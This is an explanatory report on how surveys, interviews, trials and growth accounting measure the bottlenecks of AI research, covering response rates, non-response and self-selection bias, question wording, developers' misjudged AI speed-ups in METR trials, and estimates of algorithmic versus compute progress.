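A research scientist at a frontier laboratory said human time was currently "a very key constraint on progress", but expected that constraint to disappear once models could reliably evaluate their own answers. Fifteen participants distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones.

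Compute is a natural answer in interviews about automating AI research. If AI systems can do a researcher's work, a company can add researchers by running more copies, but every copy needs chips. Automation would therefore ease the shortage of people and worsen the shortage of compute. A participant could say without contradiction that human time limits research today and that compute will limit it after automation. Economists use formal models to study how far compute and human time can replace each other, but the interviewers did not ask participants to estimate this.

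The way Field and colleagues chose participants may also have affected the answers. They looked for people who had published on self-improving AI or presented at related workshops. Of the 182 people they invited, 25 agreed, including ten found through professional contacts and recommendations. People who spend much of their time thinking about automated research may give more thought to its limits than to the delays in their current projects.

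### What interviews can and cannot show

Interviews are good for finding out how a problem arises. A survey could record that a company was unhappy with its labels, but it took an interview to trace the problem to a specification that companies had interpreted differently. Interviewers can also ask what someone means by "compute" or "performance", and hear about constraints that few questionnaires would list, such as another department having no reason to help.

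A fairly small number of interviews can uncover most common problems. If a problem affects a share p of practitioners, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen people has it is:

Chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a problem affects 5% of practitioners, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of 45 interviewees will mention it. This assumes that anyone affected would mention it, which is more likely if the interviewer asks about the right subject.

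Estimating how common compute limits are would take many more people than the 25 Field interviewed. Eleven of them, or 44%, named compute as a limit, but even if the 25 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 63%. Some participants may also have considered compute a limit without mentioning it, since conversations took different directions. Only one person coded the interviews for constraints, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have counted the same eleven.

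Nahar and colleagues deliberately sought as much variety as possible in their interviewees' jobs, companies and countries, and towards the end they recruited people who could fill gaps in what they knew. This is good for finding different kinds of problems, but it makes the sample less typical, so the number of participants who mentioned a problem is weak evidence of how common it is elsewhere. The researchers sent a draft to their interviewees, and the ten who replied broadly agreed with it. Their agreement makes the descriptions more credible, but it doesn't make the sample more representative.

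### Different work and different questions

People who build products mostly described unclear goals and trouble with data and with working alongside colleagues from other professions, whereas people asked about automating AI research named compute more than twice as often as data. Differences in their work probably explain part of this gap. A bank that wants to predict which customers will leave may need only a modest computer, but it needs someone to explain what its records mean. A frontier laboratory has to divide its chips between experiments, training and customers.

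CSET's survey supports this explanation, because all respondents answered the same questions and heavy users of compute still worried more about running short. The study of agent builders also helps separate the effect of people's work from the effect of when they were studied, since agent builders working long after large language models arrived had difficulties similar to those of the earlier product teams.

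But the studies also asked about different things. The engineers described projects they had worked on, while Field's participants discussed a future in which AI systems do the research. The views of staff at frontier laboratories may also partly reflect who chose to work there, since participants from those laboratories said that "deep believers" in AI progress often leave academia to join them.

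The two groups are closer than the counts suggest on one point, since someone in each was short of a knowledgeable person's time. The frontier researcher who complained about human time wanted models that could judge their own answers, so that people would no longer have to. One of Nahar's participants, who struggled to understand a client's data, wanted to spend "a week or two with one person" who could explain it. A survey could have recorded this shortage under several different headings.

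## Who is asked and who answers

Product engineers and people close to the frontier named different obstacles, so a survey's result depends partly on who is asked. It also depends on who answers, and in every survey where the number of invitations is known, most people invited did not reply.

The table compares the main surveys and includes one set of interviews for contrast. The figures for the latest AI Impacts round come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the same number of respondents analysed.

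| Survey | Population | Sampling frame | Invited | Analysed | Response rate | Frontier laboratory staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, 2022 | AI researchers in the United States | Authors at 20 AI venues from 2016 to 2021, plus LinkedIn profiles | 31,066 listed | 533 | 1.7% if CSET wrote to everyone listed | Unknown |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | AI researchers in any country | Random half of 2021 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | About 4,300 | 738 | 17% | Unknown |
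| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers in any country | 2022 authors at six venues | 20,066 | 2,778 | 15% of working addresses | Unknown, but too few industry staff overall |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | AI researchers in any country | 2023 authors at the same six venues | 19,874 | 1,580 of 2,052 | 10% | Probably too few |
| Amershi and colleagues, 2019 | Microsoft staff who work with AI | Internal mailing lists | 4,195 | 551 | 13% | No separate figure |
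| Kalinowski and colleagues, 2022 | Practitioners in any country | None (partner companies and social media) | Unknown | 188 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Prolific, 2026 | Practitioners, countries unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | 121 | Unknown | Some, number unpublished |
| Field and colleagues, 2025 (interviews) | Researchers interested in automated AI research | Publications, workshops and personal contacts | 182 | 25 | 14% | Seven current, four former |

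### What counts as a response rate

A survey's response rate depends on which responses are counted and who is included in the total. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) lists six standard formulas. The strictest divides the number of complete responses by the number of people who might have been eligible, and a second also counts partial responses.

CSET's list had 31,066 people. If CSET wrote to all of them, the response rate was 1.3% counting only the 410 complete answers, or 1.7% with the 123 partial ones. The rate among people who received the invitation could be somewhat higher, because some addresses came from papers up to six years old and people often lose a university address when they leave. If a third of the addresses no longer worked, that rate would be about 2.6%, including partial answers.

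AI Impacts could make this correction for 2023 because it counted the emails that bounced. Of its 20,066 invitations, 1,607 bounced, so the 2,778 responses are 13.8% of all addresses and 15% of working ones. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys where the median response rate was 26%, but the predicted rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. AI Impacts matched or exceeded that predicted rate in both of its large rounds, while CSET fell far short of it.

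According to Portfolio, the 2024 survey team removed respondents it had invited by mistake, nearly a quarter of the total, which cut the sample from 2,052 to 1,580. The published 10% response rate includes these people in both the invitations and the responses. It's still a fair estimate for the intended researchers if the two groups were equally likely to reply.

### Coverage error

Coverage error arises when the sampling frame differs from the population a survey is meant to describe. One form is inviting people by mistake, as happened in 2024, but the team could identify and remove them. People missing from the frame are a harder problem because reminders can't reach them.

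In 2023, AI Impacts collected the names of about 21,800 authors and found email addresses for 92% of them. After failed deliveries, it had working addresses for about 85%. The larger gap is between people who publish and people who build AI, since an engineer who keeps thousands of chips running through a training run may never write a conference paper.

This gap is probably growing at the companies that matter most to the usual view of compute. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks its sample has too few researchers from frontier companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues the survey recruits from. The team also warns that the sample doesn't represent the AI industry as a whole.

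Surveys that miss these people probably understate the importance of compute, since CSET found that heavy users of compute worried about it most. But the effect could be small, or even reversed on some questions. A laboratory employee with plenty of chips may be waiting for a colleague to review an experiment, and one of Field's frontier interviewees named human time as a key constraint.

In an earlier preview, CSET described its survey population as workers and students who publish AI research. Its list also reached beyond that group by including LinkedIn profiles, but these made up only about an eighth of the list. Even a random sample of engineers may include very few from the handful of companies that train the largest models.

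Even a complete list of current researchers would leave out people who had quit the field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys used for forecasting may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about the field. Surveys about bottlenecks risk a related bias when they draw on publication lists, which contain people who had enough of every input to finish a paper. A student who left the field without publishing, whether for lack of GPUs or because nobody could supervise the work, would not appear on CSET's list.

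### Non-response bias

Non-response bias can distort a survey's result even if the list of people invited is perfect. It arises when people who answer differ from people who don't in a way that is relevant to the question.

Suppose a survey goes to 10,000 researchers, of whom 3,000 are short of compute. If 5% of those 3,000 and 10% of the other 7,000 reply, there will be 150 replies from the first group and 700 from the second. Researchers short of compute will make up 17.6% of the 850 respondents, compared with 30% of the researchers who were sent the survey.

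If the response rates were reversed, with 10% of the people short of compute answering and 5% of the rest, the survey would report 46%. Either pattern is plausible. Researchers with demanding training runs may have no time for questionnaires. But the National Research Council notes that people's interest in a topic affects whether they take part, and a survey about compute may attract people frustrated by a lack of it. If that happened in CSET's survey, it overstated how often compute holds projects back, which would strengthen its conclusion that other shortages matter more.

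The size of the error follows from a short formula. Let p be the true share of people short of compute, a their response rate, b everyone else's, and r the overall response rate:

Error = p × (1 − p) × (a − b) / r

In the first example this is 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.05 − 0.10) / 0.085, or about −12 percentage points. Multiplying both groups' response rates by ten doesn't change the result, because the numerator and denominator both grow tenfold. If half of the first group and all of the second answered, the overall response rate would be 85%, but the survey's result would still be 17.6%.

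A low response rate does not prove that a survey is biased. Social Science Space's *The Nonresponse Challenge to Surveys and Statistics* (2013), which summarises a volume of research, says that response rates alone are poor indicators of bias and that raising them can increase bias. Suppose reminders in the first example raise the response rate from 5% to 6% among people short of compute and from 10% to 20% among the rest. The overall rate nearly doubles, from 8.5% to 15.8%, but the share of respondents who are short of compute falls from 17.6% to 11.4%, which is further from the true share.

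According to the same summary, rising non-response makes bias more likely. A high response rate also limits how large the error can be. Suppose 20% of respondents would buy compute first, roughly what CSET found. If 85% of the people invited had answered, the true share among everyone invited would be between 17% and 32%, depending on whether none or all of the non-respondents agreed. At a 15% response rate, the range is 3% to 88%, and at 1.7% it is under 1% to nearly 99%.

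The response rate can't narrow the range of results that CSET's full sample might have given, even though nobody seriously expects the non-respondents to all agree. Trusting the survey therefore requires evidence about the people who did not answer.

### AI Impacts' checks on its respondents

AI Impacts has published much more of this evidence than CSET. In a 2023 pilot, it offered $50 to 5% of the people on its list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered $50 responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. It also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. According to its *FAQ*, repeated reminders raised response rates in 2022 from 8–9% to about 17%.

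The invitation described the subject vaguely, as the future of AI progress, because mentioning AI's dangers would have given people with strong views about them more reason to answer. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, but 95% of those who answered at least one question finished it.

Grace and colleagues looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The largest difference was that people in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as researchers in general, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

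How much the missing industry staff matter depends on how far their views differ from everyone else's. Suppose 30% of non-respondents work in industry, which makes the share among respondents about 18%, and that 60% of industry staff would name compute as the main bottleneck, compared with 30% of everyone else. Then about 35% of respondents would name compute, compared with about 38% of everyone on the list. These shares are invented, but they show how a large imbalance in the sample can cause a small error.

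Grace and colleagues found that most of the characteristics they examined had no statistically significant link with forecasts about human-level AI. One exception was that respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected it 11 years earlier than the others. The team did not report the same test for its question about how much compute, data and researchers had contributed to progress. The result could be different there, since industry staff might agree with academics about when human-level AI will arrive but disagree about what is holding it back.

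The *FAQ* defends the survey mainly against a different complaint, that people worried about AI risk are more likely to answer. Its best evidence is that respondents who had thought little about the social effects of advanced AI gave the same median risk as the whole sample, 5%. This answers that complaint well, but it doesn't show whether people short of compute were more or less likely to respond.

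AI Impacts accepts that some bias may remain and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether their answers differ. In 2024 it also gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they had declined. Only twelve did, far too few to represent the thousands who gave no explanation. Two of the twelve said they had declined partly because they objected to the possible consequences of such research.

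CSET's published checks are more limited. CSET redid its figures with only the complete responses, which shows whether people who gave up partway affected the results. But this check and the one with the 47 extra respondents cover only people who answered at least some questions, so they can't show what the rest of the list thought (98% of it, if CSET did write to everyone).

### Self-selection

In a self-selected sample, people join by responding to an open call or turning up at an event. If a survey team instead invites a known list of people, those who choose not to answer can still cause non-response bias, but the team can compare them with those who did answer. With an open call on social media, such as the one Kalinowski and colleagues used, nobody knows how many people saw the invitation, so the team can't calculate a response rate or identify the non-respondents.

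People who attend an event can answer very differently from people surveyed from a list. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the organisers asked the audience a question adapted from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with a median of 5% in the AI Impacts survey.

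Self-selection was probably one reason, since people who attend an event on AI risk are likely to be interested in it already. But the paper also points to differences in wording and answer format, and to more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. The audience also wasn't made up of AI researchers, so the gap doesn't measure self-selection alone.

A sample drawn from the right employers can also be unrepresentative of their staff. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article from SMARTmania, describes video interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research recorded with 22 people. Twelve of the interviews had appeared by the time of the article, all with current or former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Palisade acknowledges that it found participants through its own contacts, that people with something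 to say were the most likely to agree, and that members of safety teams are over-represented.

Palisade wanted to publish individuals' views and did not claim to measure how common they are. If a survey of bottlenecks recruited people the same way, its results would depend on which jobs they happened to have. A safety researcher may need expert evaluators while a colleague who trains new models is waiting for chips. Including 22 people from frontier laboratories would not help much if nearly all of them did the same kind of work.

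### Counting people or counting influence

Even with a perfect sample of researchers, a survey team has to decide how much each answer should count. Teams often use weights to correct for uneven response. In the earlier example, giving double weight to respondents who were short of compute would correct the result from 17.6% to the true 30%. This works only if the team knows how response rates differed, and it still counts everyone in the population equally.

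For the pace of the most capable systems, an equal say may be the wrong choice. Take an invented population in which 5% of researchers work at frontier laboratories. Of these, 80% name compute as the main bottleneck, compared with 20% of everyone else. A head count gives:

0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23%

Now suppose that frontier laboratories account for 90% of progress in the most capable systems, and weight the two groups by their contributions:

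0.90 × 80% + 0.10 × 20% = 74%

None of these numbers comes from a survey. They show that compute can be the main bottleneck for fewer than a quarter of researchers and still be the main bottleneck for the people who produce most frontier progress. Given these opinions, if answers are weighted by contribution to progress, compute gets a majority whenever the laboratories account for more than 50% of progress.

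The 23% measures how many researchers see compute as their main bottleneck. A government that wants to help as many researchers as possible should use this figure, in line with Musser's argument about policy. The 74% is closer to the figure needed to forecast when better frontier models will arrive, or to judge how much export controls on chips would delay them. CSET and AI Impacts both report head counts, so their results are better suited to showing how many researchers see a bottleneck than to forecasting progress.

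Weighting responses by influence also has problems. The 90% is a judgement, because a laboratory may train the year's best model with a method that a university group published first, and there is no agreed way to divide the credit. Staff within a laboratory also differ in how much they know about its shortages, and the manager who divides the chips between teams may know more about them than a hundred engineers do.

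The weighted result would also depend on very few people. A random sample of 500 from this invented population would include only about 25 people from frontier laboratories, and their answers would carry 90% of the weight. The margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, compared with less than 4 for the head count. Recruiting 250 laboratory staff would reduce it to between 4 and 5 points, if they were representative of their colleagues. The survey would also have to record who works at a frontier laboratory, because a category as broad as "industry" groups laboratory staff with engineers at companies that have never trained a large model.

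## How wording and self-report shape the answers

Even a survey of every researcher at a frontier laboratory could mislead, because answers also depend on how the questions are worded and how well people can judge their own work. AI Impacts has measured the effect of wording by giving random groups of researchers different versions of the same question.

### The AI Impacts wording experiments

In 2023, AI Impacts asked in two ways when human-level AI would be feasible. Some participants saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and said how many years it would take to reach each one. Others saw three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and gave the probability of human-level AI by each date. Grace and colleagues report that participants who saw probabilities gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within 17 years, while those who saw dates gave the same chance within 34 years. Participants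 were assigned to the groups at random, so the wording almost certainly caused the gap. The published forecast of 2047 combines both versions. Using only one would have produced a date near 2040 or near 2057.

Forecasts for tasks and occupations differed even more. The 1,714 participants asked when machines would outperform people at every task gave an even chance of this by 2047. The 774 asked when machines could do every occupation gave an even chance by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues do not know why they are 69 years apart. The choice of word may explain the gap, but the questions also differed in other ways. Before forecasting when machines could do every occupation, participants had considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated.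 Thinking about the hardest job to automate could easily lead someone to forecast a later date.

It is hard to know in advance which changes in wording will affect the answers. Half of the participants in 2023 saw an extra example in the definition of AI safety research, and it made no difference to their answers. But in another study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million between versions of the question. Their estimates were much lower when the question gave the odds of other unlikely events.

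All of these questions were about forecasts, many for events decades away. The answers show that experts can be very sensitive to framing, but not how large the effect is for questions about bottlenecks. A researcher who waited three weeks for GPUs last month can remember the wait, and might give the same answer under any wording. But participants had no such memory to draw on when AI Impacts asked how a decade with half as many researchers would have gone.

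### How the format can change the ranking

CSET asked respondents to rate each input, choose one use for extra money, and select any kinds of government help that would be useful. Compute's ranking changed from question to question. The questions were about different things, but a change of format alone can also change how answers rank.

Take 100 invented researchers who score how badly a shortage of each input slows their work, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

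| Researchers | Compute | Data | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 35 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 25 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The next table shows what a survey would report about these same 100 people in each format.

| Format | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the worst shortage | Compute (40) | Staff (35) | Data (25) |
| Choose the two worst shortages | Data (100) | Staff (60) | Compute (40) |
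| Rate each shortage, counting scores of 5 | Compute (40) | Staff (35) | Data (25) |
| Rate each shortage, counting scores of 4 or 5 | Data (100) | Staff (60) | Compute (40) |
| Rank all three, using the average position | Data (1.75) | Staff (2.05) | Compute (2.20) |

Everyone names data as their worst or second-worst problem, so data ranks first whenever second choices are counted. The largest group names compute as its worst problem, but the other 60 people call it their least serious. The rating question can put either data or compute first, depending on which scores the survey team counts.

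Splitting an option can also change the result. Suppose the list offers "researchers" and "engineers" instead of "staff", and the 35 people whose main shortage is staff split 20 to 15. In the choose-one format, both options then rank below "data". A sponsor could therefore get a convenient ranking even if every respondent answers honestly.

Practitioners' real opinions may be less evenly balanced than their ratings suggest. Alwin and Krosnick's *The measurement of values in surveys* compared ratings with rankings of valued qualities, using the 1980 General Social Survey of US adults. The two methods put the qualities in a similar order overall but gave different pictures of how individuals' preferences fit together. Krosnick and Alwin's *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis* tested one possible reason for such differences, that ratings let people avoid hard choices. For example,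 a manager can rate compute, data and staff all as extremely important without indicating which should get the next dollar.

CSET's finding about staff looks fairly robust to question format, since staff or skills came first both when respondents rated the inputs and when they had to choose one. A lead of a few points in a single format is much weaker evidence.

### Missing options, order and vague words

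An "other" box only partly makes up for a missing option. In 2023, 1,345 participants in the AI Impacts survey rated how much concern each of eleven possible AI scenarios deserved. Only 115 of them, about 9%, added a scenario of their own, though three-quarters of those thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Similarly, many people who would tick "unclear instructions" on a list of bottlenecks may never think to write it in.

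The order of the options can matter too. People tend to favour options near the top of a list they read and near the end of a list they hear, so careful survey teams shuffle the options for each respondent. Earlier questions can also influence later ones. If respondents spend ten minutes answering questions about human feedback before being asked to name the biggest bottleneck, they may be more likely to name feedback.

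When a survey uses vague words such as "cost", two people can give the same answer and mean different things. Grace and colleagues found the same ambiguity in "concern". Participants could have called a scenario concerning because it was likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and the answers do not show which.

Questions that sound similar can also measure different things. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) reports a survey of 2,898 engineers about GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Of these, 86% were satisfied with it, but around 60% said it saved them less than an hour. Nearly 400 were very satisfied even though they saved only 30 minutes a week. Someone who saw only the satisfaction figure might have expected a much larger effect on the engineers' work.

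Survey questions that ask people to agree or disagree with a statement can hide negative answers. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, gives the example "My productivity is improved using the AI tool". Someone who disagrees may have become slower or noticed no change. Similarly, someone who disagrees that more compute will drive AI progress might think that extra compute won't help, or that the field won't get any.

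### A more neutral question

Many survey researchers once believed that no wording was best and that all were equally informative, according to Krosnick, who wrote that this view was facing challenges from many directions. For bottlenecks, a better question might read:

> Think of the AI project that took up most of your working time in the past three months. Suppose you had had 10% more of one of the following during that time. Which would have brought the project's next result forward the most?
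>
> - Computing time
> - Usable data
> - Ratings, corrections or reviews from people outside the team
> - Researchers' working time
> - Engineers' working time
> - Time with the people who set the project's goals or know its subject
> - None of these would have made a noticeable difference
> - Something else (please describe)
> - I don't know

This question lists compute, data, staff and communication together, with the same percentage increase for each, and ties the answer to a project the respondent remembers. It also avoids the word "cost". The survey team would shuffle the first six options and decide before seeing any results whether to add the two kinds of staff together.

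The question would help to identify what limits the work, but not necessarily the best thing to buy, since 10% more engineering time may cost far more than 10% more compute. To check whether this matters, the team could give a random half of respondents a version with "$10,000 more to spend on" in place of "10% more of". In both versions, though, respondents must imagine something that did not happen, and a trial of software developers shows how wrong such judgements can be.

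### Developers who misjudged their own speed

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran the trial between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 developers completed 246 real tasks in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Before each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI tools. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

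Before the study, the developers forecast that AI would cut their task times by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut them by 20%. Tasks actually took an estimated 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Economists and machine-learning specialists were even further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers were reasonably good at judging time in other ways. Tasks that they expected to be long usually were, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times (1 would be perfect). The trial relied on their reports of how long they had spent on each task, some of which METR compared with screen recordings. But they could not report how long the same work would have taken under the other condition. METR could estimate that only because the coin flip created two comparable sets of tasks.

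Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing the slowdown to all developers. The developers they studied knew their code extremely well and worked on large, mature projects, and AI might help much more with a small new project or unfamiliar code. The evidence that developers misjudge how much AI helps them is also limited, because the 39-point gap comes from just 16 developers and METR knows of no other study that measured perceived and actual gains for the same people on the same scale.

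Broader evidence also suggests self-reports are too favourable, though by a smaller margin. Wittig and colleagues collected 167 results on productivity with AI coding assistants. Of the 90 that relied on developers' perceptions, 71% were positive, compared with 55% of the 77 that used objective measures. The difference was statistically significant, but the researchers call the test exploratory because many results came from the same papers.

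Self-reports and measurements sometimes agree. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of survey respondents said AI coding tools had made them more productive. Computer logs showed that the amount AI users typed grew by 587 characters a month, compared with 75 for non-users. But developers can type more without producing better software, so the logs support the claim that productivity rose but don't show by how much.

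### METR's follow-up trial and usage survey

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers, more than 800 tasks and newer AI tools. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, and 4% less for the newcomers. Both confidence intervals include zero, while the interval for the slowdown in the first trial ran from 2% to 39%.

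METR considers the new results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of the developers METR surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. The missing tasks were likely the ones where AI would have helped most, so the true gain was probably larger than the estimate. METR thinks AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

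Trials are an imperfect check on surveys. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run studies, nearly all randomised trials, of how AI affects human performance. The experts said that AI systems can change during a study, that users' skills can change with them, and that it is hard to keep a control group from using AI.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how AI tools affected their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median answers to three questions about the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times.

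Someone can truthfully report both a large speed-up from AI and little change in the value of their work. Suppose they spend a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and do everything else at the usual speed. Their overall speed-up is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9 times, but if the website hardly matters, the value of their work barely changes. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Records of seven staff members' work suggested that AI cut the time needed for the tasks they used it on by a factor of about 1.5 to 13, but the analysis treats this as an upper bound on their real gain.

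METR designed two questions to get equivalent answers, but the answers differed noticeably. Someone who says they would need two months without AI to do what they did last month should also say that, without AI, their work last month would have been worth about half as much.

METR has other reasons to be cautious about the survey. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and it found others through GitHub, social media and its staff's contacts. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could check public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

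### Judging speed and judging constraints

It would be wrong to use METR's 39-point gap to correct CSET's percentages, because none of METR's studies asked about bottlenecks. To judge their own speedup, developers have to guess how long a task would have taken without AI, whereas a researcher who waits three days for a GPU, or loses a project because a hospital won't share its data, has experienced the shortage directly.

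The trial is more relevant to questions about what would have happened with more of an input. A team may correctly report that it waited two weeks for chips, but wrongly believe that it would otherwise have finished two weeks earlier. If it spent those two weeks repairing its data, it would have had to wait for the data even with chips available immediately.

### Shortages that people work around

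People also adapt to shortages by choosing projects that fit their resources. One CSET respondent said they would love more compute but were "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked", and that there were several lifetimes' worth of such projects. This person could truthfully report that compute was not holding back any current project.

Suppose 50 out of 100 researchers can't get the compute their best ideas need. Forty of them switch to smaller projects, and ten pursue their ideas anyway. A survey about current projects would show that 10% are short of compute, but would miss the 40% who would be doing different work if they had more.

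Questions about rejected projects can reveal some of the work that a lack of compute prevents, but only if people remember the ideas they rejected. Many CSET respondents had never rejected a project for lack of compute, and Gelles and colleagues inferred that some researchers already have enough for the work they want to do. That is probably true, but other respondents may have stopped considering projects that need more. METR's second trial shows how much this kind of selection can hide, because developers held back the tasks for which they most wanted AI.

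Researchers adapt to other shortages too. A team without a roboticist is unlikely to propose a robotics project, so adaptation does not prove that surveys understate compute shortages more than staff shortages. But adaptation may hide permanent shortages better than sudden ones. A new researcher soon learns how many GPUs the department owns and plans around them, but cannot plan for a colleague who resigns halfway through a project. If compute shortages are usually more predictable than staff shortages, respondents will mention them less often than their effect on research would justify.

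The loss from a shortage also depends on what researchers do instead. If the smaller project is nearly as valuable as the one it replaced, the loss is small. To find out, a survey could ask researchers what they would work on next if compute were free, and what they would work on if they could borrow any expert. If most people named a new project for one question and their current project for the other, their answers would reveal a shortage that questions about current work miss.

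### Hypothetical budgets and actual spending

CSET's respondents were spending an imaginary budget, so they did not have to recruit the people they said they would hire or explain to a manager why they had not bought more GPUs. They may have given the answer that sounded most sensible, or one they would have changed after seeing the prices.

METR asked people how much pay they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of their salary, but some people gave a figure higher than METR's estimate of their whole wage. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers receive much of the benefit of the tools. It suggests that future surveys make the choice real by taking away some participants' access for a month.

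A research funder could use the same method to study bottlenecks. It could ask applicants to choose between GPU-hours and an engineer's time of equal price, then give a few of them, picked at random, what they chose. Applicants would have a reason to think carefully because their choice might determine what they receive.

Spending records show what people actually paid for, but they can also be misleading. The buyer may not be the person doing the research, and a long contract may reflect what a team needed two years ago. Scarcity can even reduce spending. If a laboratory cannot legally buy the chips it wants, it may spend very little on chips, and compute would then look unimportant in its accounts.

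### When self-report is the best source

Financial accounts and computer logs contain no trace of a project that nobody proposed, and they rarely show why a team gave up on one, so asking people is often the only way to find out. METR values surveys because they can answer questions that other methods cannot, are cheap, and can cover many kinds of work.

The best person to ask depends on the question. To measure how much AI tools help a company, METR recommends surveying managers or people who study productivity. A manager who allocates chips knows which requests the company refused, but an engineer whose request was refused knows what they did instead and whether the delay mattered.

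Survey respondents are less reliable about amounts, such as how much compute they used. In CSET's survey, 18% of industry researchers and 9% of academics gave neither the GPU-hours nor the cost of their most compute-intensive project. Analysts can get the hours from a cluster's logs and ask the researchers what they would have done with more compute.

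## What spending, experiments and growth accounting show

Researchers can check some survey answers against published models, company accounts and experiments, which don't rely on anyone's view of their own work. They have used these sources to estimate how much of the field's progress came from compute, how laboratories divide their money, and whether more researchers could make up for fewer chips. The estimates differ widely, partly because frontier laboratories publish so little.

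### Dividing progress between compute and algorithms

Economists use growth accounting to divide a rise in output among its causes. They measure how much inputs such as machines and labour have grown, estimate the effect of that growth, and credit the rest to better methods. In AI, researchers collect models with known training compute, performance and release dates, then estimate how performance rises with compute. If a result that took 300 units of compute one year takes 100 the next, they credit the threefold reduction to algorithms. If developers also use four times as much compute, their "effective compute" has grown 12-fold.

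Nobody measures the algorithms directly. Better data, more careful engineering and errors in the compute figures all end up in the remainder too.

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed hundreds of models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the earlier team found algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, while training compute grew by seven powers of ten. A gain of 22,000 times is about 4.3 powers of ten, so on a logarithmic scale compute accounts for roughly 62% of the growth in effective compute and algorithms for 38%.

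The 22,000-fold gain works out at nearly threefold a year, but Epoch AI's range for the annual figure is 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The economist Parker Whitfill has also criticised the method for assuming that all developers have equally good algorithms and data at any one time, when some laboratories are clearly ahead. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, the analysis can attribute the effect of one to the other. Anson Ho, who led the original study and wrote Epoch AI's review, accepts that the true rate could be up to nine times slower.

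### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Ho and colleagues also assumed that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one. They tried versions of their analysis without this assumption and judged the effect of scale negligible. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments and concluded the opposite.

Gundlach and colleagues first took a small modern Transformer and switched its components back to older versions, one at a time, to measure how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the newer components had less than doubled efficiency. Compared with an LSTM, a leading design for language models before the Transformer, all the improvements together gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Even after adding published estimates for techniques they had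 not tested, they could explain only a 76-fold gain, far short of 22,000-fold.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When the team extended both trends to the compute budgets of 2023 and added the other improvements, the total gain over the LSTM was 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from the move to the Transformer and from Hoffmann and colleagues' rule for dividing compute between model size and data.

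The 3,360-fold figure is fragile. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations, while the 2023 budgets in the analysis are over 100,000 times larger. A small error in the slope of either trend becomes a large error when extrapolated that far. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on datasets, and they acknowledge that better settings might have narrowed the gap between the two designs. The widening gap at small scale is much better supported because they measured it directly.

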